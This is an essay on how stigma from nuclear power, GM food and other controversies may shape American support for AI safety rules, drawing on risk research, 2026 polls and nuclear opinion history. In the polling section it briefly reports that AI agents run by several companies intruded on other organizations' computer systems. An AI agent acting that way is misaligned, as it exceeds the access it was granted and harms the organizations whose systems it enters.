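# How Past Technology Scandals Shape Public Support for AI Safety Rules

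## How a technology acquires a stigma, and the AI rules under debate

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is taking shape in countries that have argued for decades over other technologies. Public controversies over nuclear power, genetically modified food and research on embryonic stem cells, which scientists take from very early human embryos, each influenced the rules that governments adopted. Computing has since had its own scandals. Governments are now deciding how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and it is an open question whether the older disputes affect which AI rules people will support.

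If past technology scandals do shape public support for AI safety rules, one likely route is inherited stigma, which is distrust of a new technology that comes from a scandal or controversy over an older one. Few studies have directly measured this for AI. Researchers know much more about how a single technology acquires a stigma, mostly from American work on nuclear and chemical hazards between the 1970s and the 1990s.

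### What stigma means

In ancient Greece, a stigma was a mark that signified a person's disgrace. *Technological Stigma* (Gregory, Flynn and Slovic, 1995) applied the word to technologies, places and products that people see as unduly dangerous. Stigma differs from ordinary fear of a hazard partly because people shun the stigmatized thing for having been good and gone bad, as when oil covers a clean beach or a trusted painkiller turns out to contain poison. On this account, prestige is the opposite of stigma, and a technology can go from one to the other. Nuclear energy went from prestige to stigma after its promoters had spent the 1950s promising cheap, safe power.

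Stigma, for a technology, is therefore a lasting negative mark that leads people to avoid or distrust it more than its measured harm would explain. That excess is hard to check, but *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023), a chapter on resistance to nuclear reactors from the National Academies, which advise the US government, describes an experiment that comes close. Abdulla and colleagues asked 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone saw the same facts about six energy sources, including how much death and illness each causes, but only half saw the sources' names. Those who didn't know which source was nuclear gave it about 26% of the supply, compared with about 19% among those who did. The seven-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the word "nuclear" reduces support for the technology, though it may include worries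 that figures for death and illness leave out, such as weapons.

A stigma can still be deserved. Kunreuther and Slovic (1999), in *Coping with Stigma*, pointed out that a restaurant with poor hygiene ought to lose customers, and that the fear of losing them keeps other restaurants clean. They were unsure how to judge the collapse in British beef sales after reports that a cattle disease might kill people. The reaction was a public health triumph if it prevented an epidemic but needlessly ruinous if the danger was tiny, and in 1999 scientists could not tell which. The same judgment is harder for AI because many of the harms people fear are in the future and nobody can measure them. Calling distrust of AI a "stigma" therefore prejudges whether it is deserved.

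### From an event to a demand for rules

Some hazards attract stigma much more easily than others. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed studies in which psychologists ask people to judge hazardous activities and technologies, and argued that well-meant safety policies may fail if officials do not understand those judgements. An early study by Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) had only 76 participants, but other researchers have since replicated its main result many times. People rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of most scales, seeing it as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. They rated medical X-rays far less harshly, though these also expose people to radiation. Researchers usually use the term "dread" for the degree to which a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed. Dread helps explain why people who willingly go skiing object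 to a reactor that is much less likely to kill them.

Dread makes a technology vulnerable to stigma, but something usually has to trigger it. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) used communications theory to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause an uproar. They argued that whoever passes on a message about danger also strengthens or weakens it, so a hazard's effect on the public can grow or shrink a great deal as the message spreads. They called this the social amplification of risk. Their favourite example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which damaged a reactor core but, in their judgement, released radiation that was unlikely to kill anyone.

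After the event, scientists, regulators, journalists, activists and neighbours all relay the news, and each chooses which parts to pass on. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the effect depends on how much information there is, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols come with it. During the Three Mile Island accident, reporters passed on a warning that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. A large volume of coverage can also frighten people, even when it is balanced, because reassuring reports do not reliably offset alarming ones.

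People then decide what the event means, and the number of victims can matter surprisingly little. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider concern, because people think they understand trains. A small mishap in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more concern if people read it as proof that nobody understands or controls the system. An event that people take as a sign of wider danger is called a signal event, however much direct harm it does. It need not be an accident, and Kasperson and colleagues list as one example an official's resignation on grounds of conscience, which suggests to the public that managers are hiding something.

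If the signal is bad enough, even the technology's name becomes unpleasant. Gregory and colleagues report that when psychologists asked people what the word "chemicals" brought to mind, the most common answer was "dangerous" or something similar. People then avoid the technology. Customers stop buying it, residents oppose new plants, and investors put their money elsewhere. Political pressure also grows. The accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter regulation and reduced use of reactors around the world. News coverage of these reactions can set off a second round. Kasperson and colleagues compared the spread to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which reach the victims, then the company, then the rest of the industry, and sometimes other industries.

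The same process can also mute public concern about a danger. In the 1980s, the American public largely ignored radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt, although both were well-documented causes of death. Kasperson and colleagues did not regard either heightened or muted concern simply as a public error. They denied that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, and thought that public alarm sometimes corrects the assessments of experts who count only deaths and damage.

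The researchers who proposed this chain called it a fledgling framework, and it is better at describing an uproar afterwards than at predicting one. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* tested parts of it on 128 hazard events. The paper concluded that amplification substantially shaped the social and economic damage, and that amplification varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard. The second finding is evidence against the idea that the media can turn anything into a scare.

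Whether fear changes what people do is more disputed. A critic named Metz argued that Americans say they dread nuclear sites but go on living and investing near them. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994), in *Stigma Happens*, replied that people cannot always afford to live where they would like, and gave cases of clear avoidance. After radioactive caesium contaminated children in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, hotels elsewhere turned its residents away and pilots refused to fly with them on board. Seven deaths from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982 cost the manufacturer more than $1 billion. These cases show that avoidance happens and can be expensive, but they are weaker evidence that it lasts or that it attaches to a whole technology. American opinion on nuclear power became more negative after Three Mile Island and again after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, but the National Academies note that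 each time it returned to ambivalence within several years.

Amplification may explain how much pressure for rules builds up, but which rules people want depends more on the frame, a way of presenting an issue that identifies a cause, a culprit and a remedy. Someone who blames a reactor accident on badly trained operators will want better training. Someone who blames a company that cut corners will want inspectors and fines, and someone who thinks the technology is beyond human control will want it shut down. A frame can also determine which question people ask. At a workshop that produced the National Academies' *Lessons from the Field of Science and Technology Studies* (2022), the policy researcher Andy Stirling complained that the nuclear industry gets people to ask what nuclear power can do, when they should be asking which energy source would be best.

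### The extra step in an inherited stigma

For a stigma to pass from one technology to another, people must also link the two. Either something about the new technology reminds them of the old one, or they apply a lesson they learned from the earlier scandal, such as that companies hide dangers.

A scandal over one product sometimes hurts similar products almost automatically, because people readily connect them. In the 1980s Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin, a famous soft cheese, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted until worldwide sales of Vacherin, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. Nuclear power had similar associations from the start. In *Images of nuclear energy*, Weart traces its reputation to images that people already held, including the bomb, the uncanny scientist with mysterious rays and the mutant monster. Some of the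 early opposition to reactors also came from people who wanted nuclear disarmament.

Links between more distant technologies are harder to establish. Kasperson and colleagues listed "repercussions on other technologies" among the effects of amplification, and suggested that Three Mile Island may have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, but they gave no measurements. The X-ray suggests that similarity alone is not enough, since it involves radiation, as reactors do, yet escaped most of the dread.

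AI has no physical ingredient in common with a reactor or a modified soybean, so any link between them must come from a shared idea, such as a technology that escapes its makers' control or a regulator that is too close to the industry. People who see AI as uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on them will dread it whether or not they have heard of Three Mile Island. If the public feels about AI roughly as it once felt about nuclear power, that therefore does not prove that AI inherited the stigma. Researchers would need to show that people have the older technology in mind when they judge AI, and that their opinions would be different if they did not.

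### The rules under debate

Proposals for AI safety rules vary enormously in detail, but most of those that the public hears about belong to one of six types.

- A pause, or moratorium, would halt the development of powerful AI systems for a time, or until developers met some condition.
- Pre-market approval would oblige a company to show a regulator that a system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must do with medicines.
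- An independent regulator with power to stop systems could investigate an AI system already in use and order the company to withdraw it.
- Disclosure and labelling rules would make companies publish facts about their systems, such as test results, and tell people when a machine has produced what they are reading or watching.
- Liability rules would make companies pay for the harm that their systems cause.
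- An international body would set common standards for many countries and check whether they keep to them.

These rules differ most in what happens while the facts are still uncertain. A pause and pre-market approval both hold the technology back until someone has shown it to be safe enough. They draw on the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before there is scientific certainty. Liability leaves the product on the market and makes the company pay if things go wrong. Labelling also leaves it on the market, and lets people decide for themselves whether to use it. A person whose picture of AI comes from reactor accidents might well lean towards holding it back, and one who thinks of food labels towards leaving it on the market, but so far this is only a guess about how an inherited stigma would affect people's preferences.

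### How worried Americans were in 2026

Public opinion on the pace of AI is better documented than opinion on most of these rules. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national US polls in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result | Democrats / Republicans |
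|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Pace of the use of AI | 59% too quickly | 64% / 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% stop or slow down | 68% / 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What US companies should do about powerful AI systems | 77% stop or slow down | Not published |
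| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace at which AI is developing in the US | 64% too fast | 76% / 54% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Pace at which AI is advancing | 71% too quickly | 82% / 59% |

In the several months before the autumn polls, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' computer systems. These incidents may be signal events, and public figures were already framing AI in competing ways. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treated the speed of development as the problem and called for moderating it. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and treated AI as a contest with China, in which "whoever wins AI, wins".

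The most instructive comparison is between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls. Both asked what companies should do, about a week apart, but the combined share choosing "stop" or "slow down" was 22 points higher in Quinnipiac's. Most of that gap came from "stop", which 12% chose in the CBS poll and 30% in Quinnipiac's, while the shares for "slow down" were close, at 43% and 47%. CBS asked about the speed of research and development and gave no reason for changing it. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems, and its options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". Stopping is easier to endorse when it has a purpose and an end point, and a pause on those terms partly resembles pre-market approval. However, the polls used separate samples, so attributing the gap to wording alone would require a split-sample experiment, in which randomly chosen groups within one survey see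 different versions of the question.

The other three pollsters asked only what people think of the pace of AI, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting any particular law. Even the CBS and Quinnipiac questions asked what companies should do, without mentioning whether the government should require it. The 77% therefore shows that people want caution, but not that they support a statutory moratorium.

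Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls with a party breakdown, but more than half of Republicans also said "too fast" in three of them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five other surveys, on general views of AI, and found more negative answers than positive ones in all five. Wording also affected those results. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a separate Quinnipiac question from September, 38% said they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned.

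That is a lot of dread, but there is less evidence of avoidance, the other half of a stigma. Quinnipiac reported in March that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it got worse.

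## Three views of what old controversies do to opinion on AI

Writers on AI disagree about how older controversies affect the public's unease about it. Some think distrust could deprive society of a useful technology, as they think it did with nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food. Others see stigma as a safeguard, because moral disapproval can slow a dangerous technology before any law does. A third group thinks that AI has inherited very little distrust from the past, and that people judge it by what it is doing to them now. Some writers supply evidence for more than one of these views.

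### Distrust as a burden

Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, a 2025 article in the American libertarian magazine, makes the claim outright. Public fear crippled nuclear power and slowed genetic engineering, it argues, and "AI risks following the same path". The argument runs:

1. Nuclear power and genetic engineering could have given people cleaner energy and better crops.
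2. Isolated events, and a frightening story that campaigners built around them, turned the public against both.
3. The restrictions and delays that followed did more harm than the hazards themselves.
4. Hostility to AI is growing in a similar way, and AI has at least as much to offer.
5. Therefore distrust could derail AI before most people have gained anything from it.

This could happen through regulation, but the article in Reason gives more space to people refusing to share their data. An AI tutor needs pupils' learning data, and a traffic management system needs drivers' locations. Both systems fail if people won't share that data, even if the law allows them.

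Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, puts more of the blame on campaigners. In a March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng accused lobbyists, politicians and some large AI companies of spreading whatever fears persuade people most. Ng argued that oil companies once did the same to nuclear power, leading to millions of early deaths from the air pollution of other fuels. Ng therefore backed a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws limiting AI development.

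Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, says in its *Weekend Interview* that regulators following the precautionary principle have in effect regulated nuclear power out of existence. That is an exaggeration, since the United States still runs dozens of reactors, although the building of new ones stalled. Thierer would still allow precaution against a harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". A catastrophic and irreversible harm could fail this test because nobody can show that it is probable, but the precautionary principle is meant for that situation. Much of the dispute over AI safety rules is about which of these adjectives apply to the harms AI might cause.

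Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, shares the fear. In a July 2026 column in The Manila Times, she argued that distrust leads to demands for restrictive regulation, as banks discovered after the 2008 financial crisis. When a crisis then comes, distrust can end the use of a whole technology, as when Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. But Woods traces the distrust to weak institutions, whereas Reason's article emphasizes isolated events and a story built on fear. Most people can't evaluate a clinical trial or a safety test, so they have to rely on whoever develops, sells and regulates the product.

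Vaccines are perhaps Woods's best example, because confidence in them fell even though there was little new scientific evidence against them. The share of Americans who called vaccination "extremely important" dropped from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. Many sceptics believe that drug companies put profits before safety and have captured their regulators, and Woods hears similar complaints about AI.

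Her remedy is nearly the opposite of Ng's. She wants technology companies to help governments build regulation that works, and thinks they harm themselves when they undermine it. She cites as evidence a survey in which 39% of Americans trusted their government to do what is right, compared with at least half of people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where people are also more excited about AI. Four hand-picked countries are weak evidence, and they differ from the United States in many ways besides trust.

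A similar worry leads some people to support safety measures for the industry's own sake. Analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that one large disaster could be "AI's Chernobyl moment", undermining trust and stalling innovation. They opposed heavy-handed rules based on speculative fears, but also opposed cuts to the government's capacity to prepare for major AI risks. If they are right, some regulation can help the industry avoid stigma.

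These writers mostly argue that history could repeat itself, which is a weaker claim than saying people's views of AI are inherited from past controversies. AI could meet the same public opposition as GM food because its makers repeat the same mistakes, even if nobody who dislikes AI has ever thought about GM food.

### Stigma as a safeguard

People who expect AI to be dangerous can accept much of the same history and draw the opposite lesson. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote for readers who feared that AI might cause human extinction but dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme. Combined with the arguments of people who put more faith in moral disapproval, the case is:

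1. Some kinds of advanced AI could be catastrophic, and nobody yet knows how to make them safe.
2. Laws may arrive too late, or miss the most dangerous work.
3. Societies have often held back valuable technologies because people thought them unsafe or wrong, and they have rarely needed a world government to do it.
4. The public does not have to understand a technology in detail to slow it down.
5. Even a few years' delay would leave more time for safety research and for politics to change.
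6. Therefore moral disapproval of dangerous AI work could protect people where the law does not.

Grace's main evidence is a list of technologies that seem valuable but have advanced far more slowly than they could have, including nuclear energy, GM food, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and human cloning. Biologists who were starting to combine DNA from different organisms organized a moratorium on their own research, then agreed on guidelines that banned certain experiments. Countries have also shown similar restraint without an explicit agreement. Hardly any country pursues genetically modifying humans, though it might make that country more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

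AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has looked at some of these cases more closely. Its paper *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering is the most useful case here because no law explicitly forbids it. According to the group's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, opposition from scientists and activists was enough to prevent even research. This somewhat supports the idea that disapproval can have the same effect as a law, though one group chose and interpreted all of these cases.

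Grace also argues, against the complaint that public fears are too crude to produce good policy, that obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work, and that people have seriously impaired genetic engineering just by not liking it. This is plausible if the only aim is delay. The argument is less reassuring for anyone who wants to stop one dangerous kind of AI and keep the rest, because a dislike of everything called AI could hinder a cancer-screening tool just as much.

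Some supporters of the safeguard view rely on moral disgust much more than Grace does. They expect that if the public came to see AI research as wicked, the stigma would spread by association. Scientists would leave for more respectable fields, investors would sell their shares, and law firms and chip suppliers would drop their AI clients. Laws would then be easier to pass because most people would already agree with them. These supporters cite human cloning and poison gas, which horrified people in the First World War before countries banned it. They also cite cannabis as a reverse case, since American states legalized it after the stigma had faded.

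On this account, a backlash could build on generations of stories, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, that have prepared people to fear artificial minds. A vivid harm, such as mass unemployment or a killing by hacked drones, could direct that fear at real companies. Supporters insist on peaceful methods, but a stigma strong enough to drive researchers out of the field could also put them in danger, and it isn't clear how anyone would control its strength.

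The usual reply to all this is that restraint in one country hands the lead to another. Grace uses a simple game to argue that this depends on how dangerous AI is. Two players each decide whether to build it, at a cost of one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, which is ten units each. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes the other's ten units. The average results are:

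| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. A stigma that both sides share could therefore keep both at zero, while a stigma in only one country would leave that country worse off than if it had joined the race. But if the chance of disaster were below 45% and the payoffs stayed the same, building would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. The threshold would be lower if extinction counted as a bigger loss.

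The less cautious country doesn't always win, either. AI Impacts points out that Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. But AI may be harder to restrain than most of the technologies on Grace's list. Governments could restrict GM crops before their economies depended on them, and reactor builders need controlled materials and large sites. AI already has a huge number of users, and a company can do much of the research where outsiders can't see it.

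Anyone who holds the safeguard view must also account for the harm that excessive caution can do. By Grace's account, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Thierer could use the same example. Grace includes it to show that restraint is common, not that it is always wise. She could "go either way" on whether any near-term attempt to slow AI is a good idea, and tentatively guesses that it is.

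### Judging AI by present experience

Both of those views give stigma a good deal of power. A more deflationary account has no single champion, but several writers supply parts of it:

1. When people say why they dislike AI, they mostly talk about jobs, bills and who is getting rich.
2. They cannot check technical claims about safety, so they go by how far they trust the companies and the government.
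3. Comparisons with nuclear weapons and nuclear power come mainly from researchers, executives and commentators.
4. Therefore public opinion on AI would be much the same if the older controversies had never happened.

There is plenty of evidence that everyday worries matter. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributes the backlash to fears of lost jobs, higher electricity prices, further gains for the wealthy and environmental damage. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reports that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, calls opposition to data centres "prosaic rather than cinematic" and says that the neighbours complain about power, land and water. He allows that vaguer worries about smart machines may underlie these complaints.

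Many people also think that AI will mainly benefit others, and they can object to it for that reason without remembering a disaster like Chernobyl. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post on the prospects for a populist backlash, cites a survey of nearly 3,000 British adults in which 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Only 10% thought it would benefit the working or middle class.

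Timing also counts against inheritance. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. The history of nuclear power hardly changed in those two years, but the chatbot ChatGPT was released. A defender of inherited stigma could still argue that people already had the old fear and only needed a reason to apply it to AI, which the poll can't rule out.

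Differences between countries also cast doubt on the idea that old scandals decide opinion on AI. If they did, the countries that suffered most from them should be among the most hostile to AI. Yet the Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans' Skepticism of AI* (2026) contrasts the sceptical United States with Japan, which experienced both the atomic bombings and Fukushima. Experts there attribute part of the gap to Japan, China and India tying AI to specific national problems, while Americans have heard no clear account of its public benefits. Jared Bernstein's *AI and Jobs* adds that American workers have a weaker safety net, that many already struggle with the cost of living, and that AI companies spend heavily on political influence. These explanations are all plausible, but none comes with a test that would distinguish it from the others.

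Trust is the best-studied part of the argument, and it also applies to the older technologies. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed earlier research and found that distrust of the institutions that produce and regulate GM food was a "compelling explanation" for opposition to it. If so, GM food and AI may have provoked similar reactions because people distrusted similar institutions, rather than because stigma spread from one technology to the other.

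However, distrust can lead people to support different kinds of rules. One study in the review found that people who distrust others in general want more government regulation, even when they believe the government is corrupt. A later study with more data suggested that they prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than big companies. People who trust neither may want AI restrained but not know who should do it.

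The claim that elites make most of the comparisons is harder to judge from elites' own writing. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, observed that prominent AI researchers and other public figures kept making headlines by comparing AI's dangers to those of the nuclear age. In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It*, Ng similarly blames leading AI companies for comparing their products with nuclear weapons, though his own comparison is with nuclear power. But he also says that a significant fraction of the public took the talk seriously, so a comparison that starts with executives can still influence public opinion.

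In his letter on propaganda, by contrast, Ng says a British study found that warnings of extinction were largely ineffective, while messages about AI in warfare and harm to the environment worked better. Both statements can be true if many people believe the warning but do little about it.

How far back "present experience" goes also matters. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted by IntelligentHQ, says that many Americans doubt they will be among AI's winners because of "the history of technology over the last 20 years". *Artificial Debates* also treats social media as the precedent. In 2022, 64% of Americans said social media had been bad for democracy, after its founders had spent years promising it would bring people together. If people carry that disappointment over to AI, their opinion of AI is partly inherited, though from Facebook rather than nuclear power.

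### Where the views disagree

People who fear a stigma on AI and people who welcome one both think that public disapproval held back earlier technologies and could hold back AI. They mainly disagree about whether that would be good. People who think AI inherits little from past controversies disagree with both groups about the facts, and surveys and experiments can test that disagreement more directly. None of the writers set out to answer all four questions below, so some entries are inferred from their arguments.

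| Question | Distrust is a burden | Stigma is a safeguard | Little is inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did scandals cause the earlier stigmas? | Largely, with help from scare campaigns. Woods gives more weight to weak institutions. | Sometimes, but moral objections can be enough, as with human cloning. | Only in part. Distrust of companies and regulators mattered more. |
| Do people compare AI with those technologies? | Some probably do, but AI could meet the same fate even if they don't. | They don't have to. Science fiction and visible harms can also turn them against AI. | Rarely. Researchers, executives and commentators make most of the comparisons. |
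| Does hearing a comparison change opinion? | Yes. Alarming comparisons make people more hostile to AI. | Yes, especially if it makes dangerous AI work seem wrong as well as risky. | Not much, unless it fits a worry that people already have. |
| Did the resulting rules do more good than harm? | More harm, according to Ng and Thierer. Woods thinks well-designed rules can build trust. | Not always, but the power to slow a technology is worth having if AI could be catastrophic. | No general answer. It depends on the rule and on whom it protected. |

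## Nuclear power, its accidents and its regulation

People who fear a stigma on AI and people who would welcome one often tell the same short history of nuclear power, in which Americans liked reactors until accidents frightened them, and the rules that followed stopped the industry from building more. Three accidents matter most. In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In April 1986, explosions tore open a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and a fire spread radioactive material for days. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

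Polls can test the first half of that history, and records of reactor orders can test the second.

### American opinion since the 1970s

Support for building new plants halved between 1977 and 1986 but has recovered twice since. The first four figures below come from CBS News polls that Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues (2011) reviewed in *Poll: Support for new nuclear plants drops*, and the last two from Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025).

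| Date | Support for new US plants | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% | Two years before Three Mile Island |
| 1986 | 34% | Just after Chernobyl |
| 2008 | 57% | Soaring petrol prices |
| March 2011 | 43% | Days after Fukushima began |
| 2020 | 43% | No recent major accident |
| April–May 2025 | 59% | Rising electricity demand from data centres |

The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the matching figures for 2011 and 2020 don't prove that opinion was unchanged between those years. Since 1994, Gallup has asked a broader question about using nuclear energy at all. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 62% were in favour in 2010 and 61% in 2025, with a low point in 2016, when petrol was cheap and a majority was opposed.

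Support for nuclear power was still growing in 2026. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup began asking the question in 2013. A majority, 53%, would still oppose a reactor in their area, down from 63% in 2001.

These recoveries count against the idea that accidents permanently stigmatized nuclear power. The experiment with unnamed energy sources found that the word "nuclear" still reduces support for the technology somewhat, but opinion has nonetheless moved a long way in both directions.

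### What each accident changed

Three Mile Island is the best documented of the three, because pollsters ran more than 40 surveys in the ten months after the accident. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compared these surveys with earlier polls and found that opposition was already growing before the accident. In October 1978, Americans opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal of earlier results.

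The accident sharply reduced support for new nuclear plants, which then partly recovered. In Harris polls, supporters had outnumbered opponents by 26 points before the accident. Their lead fell to one point just after it, rose to 19 points by August, and was 12 points in January 1980. Beliefs about safety barely changed. A week after the accident, 67% called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, compared with 64% six months before.

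Demand for stricter rules rose much more. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter regulations were in place rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after the accident. It fell to 55% in 1980 and returned to 66% after Chernobyl. This is probably the most useful result for predicting the response to an AI accident, and *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses the case for that purpose.

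People's support for nuclear rules depended heavily on the options pollsters offered. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until the safety questions were answered. Only 21% to 26% objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards, and 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. Most Americans would accept either a halt or more construction as long as it came with a promise of safety. The gap between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls on AI may reflect the same pattern.

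Chernobyl's effect is harder to isolate. It was by far the worst of the accidents, and HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports that 62% opposed new plants afterwards, the first time a majority had done so. The American Physical Society article *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* also says Chernobyl "crystallized opposition". But the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls, told IEEE Spectrum for *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* that opposition had grown strongly in the early 1980s and that Chernobyl had little effect.

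The CBS figures partly fit Rosa's account. Cooper and Sussman (2011) reported in *Nuclear Power Loses Support in New Poll* that support just after Three Mile Island was slightly above the 43% recorded in 2011. Roughly two-thirds of the fall in support between 1977 and 1986 had therefore happened seven years before Chernobyl, and some of it probably before Three Mile Island. Chernobyl may have hardened existing opinions, which would make both accounts partly right.

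Fukushima's effect on American support for nuclear power was brief. Support in the CBS series was 14 points lower after the disaster than in 2008, but petrol prices had made support unusually high in 2008. Gallup had asked about nuclear energy shortly before the disaster, which gives a much better baseline. When Gallup (2012) repeated its questions a year later, the answers were almost identical.

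The same accident also affected countries very differently. *The Accident Heard Around the World*, from Resources for the Future, reports that after Three Mile Island, opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. Austrians had voted to ban nuclear energy in 1978, before any of the three accidents. An accident can speed up a loss of support, but support can evidently fall without one, and a country's existing politics affect how much an accident matters.

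### Weapons, energy shortages and party loyalty

Rosa had another explanation for the early 1980s. Much of the growth in opposition to nuclear power stations coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. If fear of the weapons caused that growth, this is the clearest case in nuclear history of distrust spreading from one technology to another. But the main evidence is still only that the two happened at the same time, and reactor costs were also rising in those years.

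People linked nuclear power to the bomb unusually easily because the two share their physics, their name and some of the institutions behind them. Promoters had tried to separate them, and *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes how the story of a "peaceful atom" contrasted creation with destruction and calmed fears of the bomb. The separation never fully worked. De Kirby and Nordhaus's *Nuclear Cognition*, a review of 50 years of research, found that people still tend to confuse nuclear energy with nuclear weapons.

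Worry about energy supplies, by contrast, seems to raise support for nuclear power. De Kirby and Nordhaus found that the benefits people see in nuclear power predict their support better than the risks they see, and that long-term swings in opinion follow perceptions of energy scarcity. The high support of 2008 and the low point of 2016 both fit this finding, as does a poll by Bisconti Research (2026), in which people who saw energy as a more serious problem were more favourable to nuclear power. De Kirby and Nordhaus wrote to help nuclear advocates communicate better, and a finding that advocates should talk about benefits suits that purpose, but the independent polls show much the same pattern.

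Party loyalty explains who supports nuclear power better than it explains why support has changed. In 2025, 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they favoured more nuclear power plants. That 17-point gap is much smaller than the parties' 52-point gap over offshore drilling, and smaller than the 30-point gap between men and women over nuclear power. Support has risen by about 15 points in each party since 2020, so the recent recovery did not come from one party alone.

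Parties probably mattered more at first. De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that politicians, activists and intellectuals were divided over nuclear power from the 1960s onwards, with egalitarians mostly against it, and that the public later followed the views of these groups. The division was sharpest among educated and politically engaged people, who were the most likely to hear those views.

### Frames in the news, and opinions held weakly

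The best-known study of how the media presented nuclear power is Gamson and Modigliani's *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They examined television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the 1980s, and sorted the material into what they called interpretive packages. Each package consists of a central idea, or frame, and the images and catchphrases that usually accompany it.

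For two decades, progress was almost the only frame for nuclear power. Journalists paid little attention when the Fermi reactor near Detroit partially melted down in 1966. Rival frames became common in the 1970s. One presented nuclear power as a poor economic choice, and another as a threat to a simpler way of life based on renewable energy. In a third, public accountability, the blame fell on companies and the officials who were supposed to control them. In a fourth, runaway, people had created something they could no longer control. By 1979, journalists had several established ways to report a meltdown as more than a local fault.

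According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, Chernobyl strengthened the frames of accountability, runaway technology and scientific uncertainty, because few reports compared the accident with the safety record of American plants. Those frames began to weaken in 2001, when energy costs rose and California suffered blackouts.

After Three Mile Island, majorities consistently said the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, had concealed the danger, but most people still thought nuclear plants were safe. This combination fits the accountability frame and may help explain why many people wanted stricter rules but few wanted to close every plant.

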